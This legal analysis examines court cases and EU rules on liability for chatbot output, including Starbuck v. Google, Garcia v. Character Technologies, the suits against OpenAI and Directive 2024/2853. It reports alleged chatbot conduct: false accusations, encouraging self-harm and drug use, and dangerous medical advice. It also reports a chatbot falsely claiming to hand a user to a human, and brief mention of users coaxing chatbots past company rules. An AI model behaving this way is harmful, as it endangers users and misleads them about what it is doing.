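Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI systems, including false accusations of sexual assault and a false claim that he had a criminal conviction. He has the harder task of proving actual malice, because both sides accept for now that he is a public figure. He had earlier sued Meta over a similar problem but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

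On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court, a trial court, refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win, so Adams did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Google had again relied on its warnings to users, but Adams had no evidence of who had seen which warning.

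Starbuck's most unusual evidence is the AI's own output. He says the output included statements that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, constantly produced falsehoods about him. Adams answered that it was at least possible that the AI could examine its own programming and that its statements were true.

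This evidence will probably carry much less weight once the court can examine how the system works. A language model can produce a precise figure without having counted anything, and it generates descriptions of its own design the same way it generates its other answers. If the figure came from usage records, Google should have them.

Starbuck's complaints to Google are more promising. He first raised the problem publicly in December 2023, when Google's chatbot was called Bard, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department also received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. If the letters identified the same accusations and the responsible staff did nothing, a jury could conclude that Google knew its system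 was spreading falsehoods.

Even then, Starbuck must show that particular people had the necessary knowledge. In the State Farm case, the insurer could not rely on one department's ignorance of what another knew. Defamation law is stricter with claimants, because a public figure must prove actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, not just in the company as a whole. Google says that letters to its lawyers do not show what its engineers knew. Adams thought the lawyers might have passed the letters on, and Starbuck can now use discovery to find out.

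It is also unclear how specific a complaint has to be. A newspaper that receives a complaint knows which sentence to correct, because an article stays the same until someone edits it. A language model may stop producing one false accusation and produce a different one the next day. Starbuck complained about Bard in 2023, but his lawsuit concerns statements from 2025, after Google had combined Bard with its newer system, Gemini. Adams allowed him to rely on the early complaints because the systems might share a defect. Google can still argue at trial that knowing about one false accusation did not allow anyone to predict the next.

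## Product liability for harmful answers

Starbuck has to find out what particular people at Google knew. Someone physically injured by a false answer may be able to avoid that problem by suing over the chatbot as a defective product. Product liability is largely strict, so the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but usually not that anyone knew the answer would be wrong.

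The separate-entity defence is also weak against a product liability claim. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had to show that the chatbot's words counted as Aesthetify's conduct, whereas a product liability claimant treats the chatbot as a thing the company supplied. A toaster's maker can't escape liability for a fire by saying that the toaster acted on its own. A chatbot company's better argument is that the harm came from information, which courts have traditionally not treated as a product.

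### Three kinds of defect

Suppose a company sells a household-advice app, and its chatbot tells a customer to clean a drain with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and he spends three days in hospital. Under American law, he could allege any of three types of defect.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own intended design, like the one bottle in a batch that leaves the factory cracked. The app would have such a defect if a failed update had left the company's safety filter out of the customer's copy. An ordinary hallucination fits this definition poorly, because every customer uses the same model, and the model produced the dangerous answer by the same process as its correct ones. The customer could argue that the answer departed from the design because the company intended answers to be correct, but by that reasoning almost any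 design failure would also be a manufacturing defect.

A design defect affects every copy of the product. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and many require the claimant to identify a safer alternative that the company could reasonably have used. California is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden to the company, which must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In the drain case, the safer alternative might be a filter that detects questions about mixing cleaning products and answers with the warning from the label. Aesthetify learned from a complaint which word to filter, but the danger of mixing household chemicals is much easier to anticipate.

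The third type, failure to warn, means the company did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. For example, it might never have told them that the app could invent safety advice. The customer would also have to show that a warning would have changed what he did.

That warning concerns the dangers of the chatbot, not those of bleach. A chatbot that recommends the mixture without mentioning the gas has given a bad answer, but that doesn't mean the chatbot itself was sold without a warning. The distinction matters in a suit brought against OpenAI in May 2026 by the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. According to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave detailed advice on drug use and failed to warn about lethal combinations. A court may well treat that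 omission as part of the advice and ask separately what OpenAI had told users about relying on ChatGPT.

Calling liability "strict" is slightly misleading for design and warning claims, because both usually depend on what the company could reasonably have done. The evidence is therefore often similar to that in a negligence case.

Strict liability also applies only to businesses that supply the product commercially. The app company does, but a furniture shop with a free chatbot on its website is not obviously in the business of supplying chatbots. An American customer injured by the shop's chatbot might have to prove negligence instead. The main cases so far are against companies whose product is the chatbot.

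### The mushroom guide and the horseradish cure

The leading case in the company's favor is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not. Product liability had developed for physical objects, and the judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check that its books are accurate.

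The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

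Under *Winter*, a false statement in a book does not make the book a defective product, so a false statement on a screen arguably does not make the app defective. But the opinion left room for exceptions. Courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against a chart maker after a fatal crash, even though the error came from the government procedure the chart depicted. The *Winter* court compared such a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

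A chatbot can resemble either a chart or a book. Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible wants an answer for a particular situation, much as a pilot does when using a chart, while someone who asks for an essay on fungi is using the chatbot more like a book. The concern about silencing authors is also weaker when no author has expressed anything. And Putnam neither wrote nor edited its guide, whereas a developer's own model generates the answer. These are good reasons to distinguish *Winter*, but no appeals court is known to have accepted them for a chatbot.

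### What the judge decided in Garcia

Most claimants have tried to avoid the problem by challenging a chatbot's design instead of its words. The leading ruling on this approach is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

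In an order of 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. As in *Starbuck*, the ruling came before any evidence, so the judge made no finding that the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products, and that they disagree about whether online platforms are products. She found a Florida trial court's decision on Lyft useful. A man hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because his claim concerned the app itself rather than any idea in it.

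Garcia's complaint objected both to what the characters had written about sex and suicide and to how the app was designed. She alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

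| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived | Garcia had alleged defects in the app itself |
| Failure to warn | Survived | She alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence through breach of a child-protection statute | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the conversations broke the statute |
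| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | It was too early to say whether Sewell had received adequate value for his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and it was not directed at Garcia |

The wrongful death claim also went ahead. Google had not released the app, but Conway let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component, because she alleged that the company had contributed technology to the model and helped integrate it. Making similar technology public would not have been enough alone. This part of the order could matter to developers whose models power other companies' chatbots.

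All the defendants also relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech, arguing that the characters' output was speech and that users had a right to receive it. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. But she thought the defendants had only compared the output with video games and social media, without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She did not rule that chatbots' output has no constitutional protection, so the defence remained open for later.

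### Can a false answer be a design defect?

None of the design faults in *Garcia* concerned accuracy. Someone injured by false advice therefore has to identify a fault in the software beyond the false advice itself.

Conway reasoned in the order that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this would abolish the rule on information, because everything a language model writes results from its design. She probably did not intend that, since she expressly kept ideas and expressions outside the product claim.

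Commentators disagree about how much the ruling will achieve. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as confirming that courts are extending to AI systems an approach they developed for social media. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expects it to encourage more lawsuits but says early victories like this may give claimants false hope.

A claim is most likely to succeed if it concerns a safeguard that does not depend on the content of one answer. An age check clearly qualifies, and a filter that sends questions about chemical mixtures to a verified source probably does too. A claim that the chatbot should have given the correct dose is much closer to the complaint about the mushroom guide.

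A stronger argument, which no court is known to have ruled on, is that accuracy is partly a property of the software. A developer can put the same medical question to its model thousands of times, measure how often the answer is dangerous, and compare the rate under different designs. A book has no such error rate, because its text doesn't change between readings. A claimant who could show that a feasible design would have halved the rate of dangerous answers would therefore be making a recognisable design claim, though she would still have to show that the better design would probably have prevented the answer she received.

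Garcia's case will not resolve the point, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several other families' cases on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and it does not bind other judges.

### The cases against OpenAI

The largest group of undecided cases is in San Francisco. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. To show a possible alternative design, they allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also rely on consumer expectations (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

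In another family's complaint, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their son over to a human but continued the conversation itself, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Unlike the mushroom guide's errors, this alleged false statement is hard to separate from the product's design because it concerned what the product itself was doing. If the parents prove it, OpenAI will find it difficult to describe the message as mere information.

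*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI's court documents of November 2025 in *Raine* blamed the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not argue that the chatbot was responsible for itself. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the teenager had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint. In product liability, misuse generally defeats a claim only if the company could not have foreseen it, although a user's own fault may reduce the award.

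After the parents sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if a teenager may be in distress. In a federal court, Rule 407 would prevent the parents from using such changes to prove a defect. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims. In a California court, the parents may therefore be able to use the new controls as evidence that the earlier design was defective, though OpenAI can argue that an improvement does not make the previous version unsafe.

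The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) put *Raine* and other suits under common management. One judge can now handle shared legal issues and evidence, but each family still has to prove its own case. The order covered twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation was still under way on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described a Lebanese father who had joined it over the death of his 15-year-old son.

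A related wrongful death case is proceeding in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to stop it in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

### The pastor's case and other medical advice

Most of these families complain that ChatGPT encouraged or failed to interrupt dangerous behaviour. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, makes a claim more directly about false answers. In a suit filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong medical advice and drew on his faith to talk him out of going to hospital. Weeks later he had a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* says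 the suit is reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, although Samuel Nelson's parents make a similar allegation.

According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, Winters says he followed advice to stay largely immobile. Immobility increases the risk of blood clots, so his account links the answer to his injury fairly directly. He will still need medical evidence that moving more or seeing a doctor earlier would probably have prevented the embolism.

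The product's defect is harder to identify. Winters's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, has said that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice. That comparison is powerful for a jury but could weaken the product claim, because a physician's advice is a service and malpractice depends on fault. The Hangzhou court had classified generative AI as a service for similar purposes. Winters would have a stronger claim if he could show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to prioritize keeping users' trust over sending them to a doctor. The alleged use of spiritual guidance might support that argument.

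The suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*. So does a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If ChatGPT did produce a dosing schedule for one patient, that schedule was much more specific than a medical handbook, which again makes the comparison with an aeronautical chart attractive.

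OpenAI has publicly responded to Winters by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for one. This may help OpenAI on the question of what an ordinary consumer expects, but it does not rebut an argument that a safer design was available.

| Case | Alleged harm | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Mostly survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
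| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Pending in the coordinated San Francisco proceedings |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Wrongful death | Pending in federal court after the judge refused to halt it |
| Nelson family's suit | Fatal overdose after advice on drugs | No ruling known |
| Winters's suit | Pulmonary embolism after medical advice | No ruling known |
| Epilepsy suit | Death after a change in medication | No ruling known |

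No court is known to have found after a trial that a chatbot was defective.

### The new European rules

The EU has answered part of the product question with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. According to its introductory recitals, this covers AI systems even if the customer only uses them online. National laws have to comply by 9 December 2026.

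The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault if a defective product injures someone. "Manufacturer" includes a business that has a product designed for it, or puts its own name on one and presents itself as the maker. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people. A deployer that offers customers a chatbot under its own name may be liable in the same way, even if a supplier built it. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if the model was a defective component.

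A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented it, how people would foreseeably use it, and any ability it has to keep learning. According to the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. Aesthetify's autonomy argument would be unlikely to succeed under such a rule. Under the recitals, a warning is also not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

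The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps with evidence in several ways:

- Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
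- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology. This would be difficult to prove for a general tendency to hallucinate, which developers have known about for years, but perhaps easier for an unusual failure.

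### An injured patient and an overcharged passenger

Suppose a Croatian pharmacy chain launches a chatbot in February 2027. Ana asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her prescribed blood thinner, and the chatbot says yes. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. She has a stomach haemorrhage, spends a week in hospital and loses €3,000 in wages.

Ana's chat log and medical records should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order the chain to disclose its test results and earlier complaints about the chatbot. If the chain refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Bleeding is a typical result of the advice she received, so once a defect is established, the court should also presume that the defect caused her bleeding. The chain cannot defeat the claim by showing that it chose its supplier carefully or that a contract term excludes its liability. If Ana wins,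 she can recover her lost wages, her medical costs and, as far as Croatian law allows, compensation for pain.

Her brother Marko asks an airline's new chatbot about bereavement fares. It tells him, as Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt, that he can apply for the discount after flying. He pays €400 too much. The chatbot might use the same model as Ana's, and its error might be much easier to prove. Marko still gets nothing under the directive, because it compensates only for death or personal injury, damage to certain property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so his annoyance about the refund doesn't count.

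Ana's €3,000 is also a financial loss, but it resulted from her injury. Marko's is pure economic loss, which the recitals exclude, so he would have to sue in contract, for misleading information, or under consumer law. American product liability law would not help him either, because it generally excludes such losses too.

### The unanswered question about information

Ana's case has one serious weakness. Under the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The pharmacy could argue that its software worked normally and, like the Austrian newspaper, merely delivered wrong information.

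Ana could reply that the examples in the recitals are all fixed content, while the answer she received did not exist until the software generated it. Under the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution", which fits a chatbot composing an answer fairly well. It would also be odd for the law to include AI systems and mention their unexpected behaviour but exclude everything a chatbot writes. Her argument seems the better one for advice that a system generates about an individual's situation, but it is weaker if the chatbot only copied an error from a leaflet. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide which answers the law covers.

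Under a May 2026 correction, the directive covers a product only if a business first supplies it, or first puts it to commercial use, after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover standalone software. A chatbot launched in 2025 may therefore stay under the old law. If its deployer later replaces the underlying model, a claimant could argue that the change created a new product, but the directive does not specify exactly when an update counts as a new product when deciding which rules apply.

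Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that by late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only initial steps, and there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some states may have acted since.

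Delay can hurt claimants, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Ana lived in a state that had missed the deadline, its courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but could not ignore a clear national rule. She might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

National laws will also differ a little. Finland plans to keep holding manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany will generally let manufacturers use undiscoverability as a defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make it easier for a claimant's difficulties with proof to trigger a presumption. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits that.

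None of these differences helps Marko. In 2022, the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have made causation easier to prove in some fault-based claims, potentially including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

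## Warnings, terms of use and the duty to check

Marko's airline would probably reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and that he should have read the fare rules before paying. Companies often make this argument once a court has treated the chatbot's answer as theirs. They may point to a warning under the chat window, a link to the correct page or a clause in the terms of use. The Canadian tribunal and two German courts rejected the argument, while courts in Georgia and Hangzhou gave it considerable weight.

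### Customers who could have looked it up

Air Canada had a fairly good argument that the customer should have checked, because the false answer contained a link to the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal still saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of the airline's website against another. The link didn't help because its text was just "bereavement fares". A passenger would take that as further reading and have no reason to suspect that the sentence around it was wrong.

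English judges took a similar view long before chatbots. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor selling his practice overstated its income and offered the buyer papers that would have exposed the error. The buyer didn't examine them properly, but the Court of Appeal still let him out of the deal. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), a tenant hadn't checked the landlord's answers, but the judge refused to reduce the tenant's damages because the landlord had intended the tenant to rely on them. An airline that installs a chatbot to answer questions about refunds presumably intends customers to rely on its answers too.

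Aesthetify argued that its patients knew AI answers needed checking, and that they would look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The Hamm judges rejected the first point and did not separately discuss the second. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because people generally see machines as less prone to error. They cited no survey for this, but German judges may rely on their own impressions when they belong to the public in question, as they did here. That impression could become outdated as more people catch chatbots making things up, and another company might rebut it with survey evidence.

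Google made the most developed version of the argument in Munich. Its AI Overview carried a label, and symbols beside passages opened links to the sources. At the hearing, its lawyers said that users could check those links and knew that they had to. The court, LG München I, accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker generally remains liable for a statement even if further research would disprove it. The judges took the rule from press law. German courts protect people against a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, as long as the headline makes sense by itself, because many passers-by read only the headline. The judges thought the AI Overview also made sense by itself, and they found no hint in it that its content might be unreliable.

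Like the Hamm judges, the Munich judges thought the argument undermined the company's product, because an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the linked pages. That reasoning goes a little too far for a search engine, since a student can find a rough summary useful and still check it before quoting it. It is stronger when a chatbot answers questions about its own company's prices or staff, because few people would ask a clinic's chatbot about its doctors if they then had to look up the answer themselves.

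### Users who did not believe the answer

The journalist in *Walters*, Frederick Riehl, had far more reason to doubt the chatbot than Moffatt had. He already had a press release about the lawsuit and a copy of the complaint. According to Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the document, it replied that it could not read documents online. It produced the accusation against Walters only after Riehl had tried several more times. ChatGPT had also told him its knowledge cutoff date, which was earlier than the lawsuit.

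Riehl had also seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", in the order's words. Judge Cason concluded that a reasonable user like him would not have taken the answer as fact without trying to verify it. She also treated the warnings as part of the care OpenAI had taken, which helped the company on the issue of fault.

It is hard to know how much the general disclaimers contributed. Goldman (2025) observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if they are enough by themselves, nobody can win a case of this kind. The order doesn't go that far, because Cason combined the disclaimers with the warnings in the conversation and Riehl's own knowledge. Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court set no general test for what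 a reasonable AI user would believe.

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings counted against it, because a company that constantly tells users its statements are unreliable must know that it is circulating false information (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes the passage). This did not persuade Cason, but the argument has some force against a company that denies foreseeing any errors. Aesthetify, for example, said it could not have anticipated the false titles, which would have been harder to claim if it had displayed a notice that its chatbot might be wrong.

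The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, has a different objection. It argues that OpenAI should not be able to tell a court that nobody takes ChatGPT's answers seriously, because the company has encouraged people to trust them by promoting ChatGPT's high bar exam scores. The blog adds that newspapers are not protected from defamation claims just because everyone knows they make mistakes. This argument seems right about general knowledge of AI's faults, but it is less persuasive about Riehl, who had just learned from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the document it then described.

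The Hangzhou company had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen, according to CTILS, and the court found them sufficient. In comments published by 浙江法治报, Judge Xiao Wan advised the public to treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, to check its output against several sources, and never to let it make decisions for them.

Liang had done roughly what the judge recommended, and the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him money if it was wrong. A notice at the edge of the screen loses much of its value when the chatbot gives such assurances in the conversation. This made no difference to Liang, who did not believe the chatbot, but a more trusting applicant could argue that the assurances had cancelled out the warning.

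### Why the decisions differ

| | Warning or correct information | What the user believed | What the court had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Link to the correct page; the decision mentions no warning | Moffatt believed the answer | Was it reasonable to rely on it? |
| Hamm | Correct profiles elsewhere on the site; the judgment mentions no warning | Irrelevant | Was the answer likely to mislead an average patient? |
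| Munich | AI label and source links | Irrelevant | How would an average reader understand the text? |
| *Walters* | General disclaimers and specific warnings in the conversation | Riehl doubted the answer and soon disproved it | Would a reasonable reader in his position take it as fact? |
| Hangzhou | Notices on the welcome page, in the agreement and on screen | Liang saw the error himself | Was the company at fault? |

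The cases differ most clearly in what the users believed. In both cases that the company won, the user had recognized that the answer was false, and neither court had to decide the outcome for someone who trusted it.

The legal tests can also lead to different results. Cason asked about a reader in Riehl's position, and Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out that her standard allows such a reader "time for reflection". The Munich judges protected publishers against the impression left on people who read quickly and move on. A Munich court might well have prohibited the accusation against Walters even though Riehl did not believe it, since other users could receive the same answer and a German injunction does not require fault. Warnings that merely show a company was careful are therefore of little use against such an injunction.

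Whether a company is speaking about its own business also matters, but this can't explain every outcome, since Google lost in Munich over a text about somebody else. When ChatGPT summarises a lawsuit, the user can check the court file. A customer who wants to check an airline's refund rule would ask the airline, and she has already done that by using its chatbot. The airline can also correct an error once for all its customers, who would otherwise each have to discover it themselves.

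The effect of a warning's wording and position is harder to measure, because none of the three companies that lost is known to have put an explicit warning beside the false answer. The decisions therefore conflict less than their results suggest, and they do not settle how a Canadian or German court would treat a clear warning that a customer saw and ignored.

### Where a warning has to appear

Regulators have looked more closely than most courts at where companies place warnings. Italy's competition authority questioned DeepSeek's warnings. DeepSeek's terms of use mentioned possible errors, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, but an Italian user had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage, click a link and read the terms in English. The homepage and the sign-up and login pages did not mention the risk. The authority also investigated the French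 developer Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots.

In a press release of 30 April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) said it had closed the other two cases on similar terms. All three companies agreed to place permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and to warn people before they register or pay. DeepSeek's banner advises users to "always verify the accuracy" of its answers, as translated in PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek also promised to show an extra banner in the chat when someone asks about a sensitive subject such as law, medicine or money.

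The Hangzhou court set a similar rule for questions whose answers may affect someone's safety or property. For these questions, the company must give a prominent warning at the right moment, and a notice on the welcome page may not be enough. This is sensible, because people stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, even the correct ones.

These rules concern companies that said too little about their products' limits. They don't establish that a company can neglect accuracy if it gives enough warning. In Hangzhou, adequate warnings were only one of the company's duties. The Italian authority also got DeepSeek to promise to invest in reducing hallucinations, while accepting that current technology cannot eliminate them.

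American courts distinguish unclear statements from false ones. A customer, McCabe, sued over the word "cup" on the packaging of a Sunbeam rice cooker, where an asterisk led to an explanation. A federal judge in New York accepted that she had not seen the asterisk or the explanation, but did not accept that she had no need to look. In the ruling, reproduced as *Sunbeam survives cup dispute* (2025), the judge wrote that whether a statement calls for further investigation is at least partly a question of law. "Cup" can mean several sizes, so a careful buyer might well look for an explanation.

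A federal appeals court was less forgiving in *Mantikas v. Kellogg* (2018), in which shoppers complained that crackers sold as "whole grain" were mostly white flour. The court held that buyers do not have to check the ingredient list on the side of the box to correct a misleading claim on the front. A chatbot's statement that "you have 60 days to return it" is closer to the claim on the cracker box, because nothing about it would make a customer look for a footnote.

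### Terms that disclaim accuracy

A warning affects what people believe. In an exclusion term, the company accepts that the customer may have believed the answer but says it will not pay if the answer was wrong. For example, a shop's terms of use might state that the shop "accepts no responsibility for information provided by the chatbot".

The shop first has to show that the customer agreed to the term. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court held that terms linked at the bottom of each page did not bind a customer who had never clicked the link or otherwise shown agreement. People outside the conversation never agreed to the term, so it cannot defeat the Munich publishers' claims. It also does not bind a regulator or a body such as Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

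Consumer law limits the effect of terms of use. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms makes a term non-binding on the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those limiting a trader's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. A clause that frees a shop from responsibility for its chatbot's answers is very similar, although a chatbot is not a legal agent. California's main consumer protection statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, makes any waiver of its protections void.

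Under section 50 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about itself or its service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. Section 57 stops the trader from excluding liability for such information. However, the information is subject to anything the trader said to qualify it "on the same occasion". A clause in website terms that the customer never opened will therefore rarely protect the trader, but a correction displayed with the chatbot's answer may.

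Exclusion terms are more likely to protect a company when the parties are businesses or the advice is free. In *Hedley Byrne*, the case that first allowed English claims for careless advice, the claimant lost because the bank had given its opinion of a customer's finances "without responsibility". The House of Lords held that these words prevented any duty of care. In *Smith v Eric Bush* (1989), however, the same court refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The surveyor knew that such buyers usually depended on the valuation and did not commission another. Most customers who ask a shop's chatbot about returns are in much the same position. Somebody who uses a free, general-purpose chatbot to research a company's finances has a weaker complaint.

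### Leading questions

The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is responsible for a false statement that a user provoked with a slanted question, because they considered all three questions to Aesthetify's chatbot neutral. The first question named a specialist title, but it asked only whether the directors held it, and the chatbot could have said no.

Suppose the user had written, "Rick and Nick are plastic surgeons, aren't they?" This is a leading question, but an ordinary patient might easily ask it. Customers often mention what they already believe, and language models tend to agree with them. A bereaved passenger might ask, "I can still claim the discount after my flight, can't I?" A company that invites questions from the public should expect some to contain mistakes, and a human adviser would correct them. It would be harsh to deny the passenger a remedy because of how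 she phrased her question.

Chris Bakke never believed the chatbot when it agreed to sell him a Tahoe for one dollar, so a court could reject a claim by him without a special rule for leading questions. In a claim for compensation, a court can therefore ask whether the user honestly believed the answer and had good reason to.

An injunction case needs a different test, because the claimant doesn't have to show that anyone believed the answer. A consumer association could question a chatbot for an hour until it produced something false, and the company could argue that no real customer would see that answer. A court might reasonably consider whether ordinary customers are likely to ask similar questions, which the association could show with chat logs or by repeating a few simple questions. If the false answer appears only after elaborate instructions to ignore the company's rules, an injunction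 would protect almost no one.

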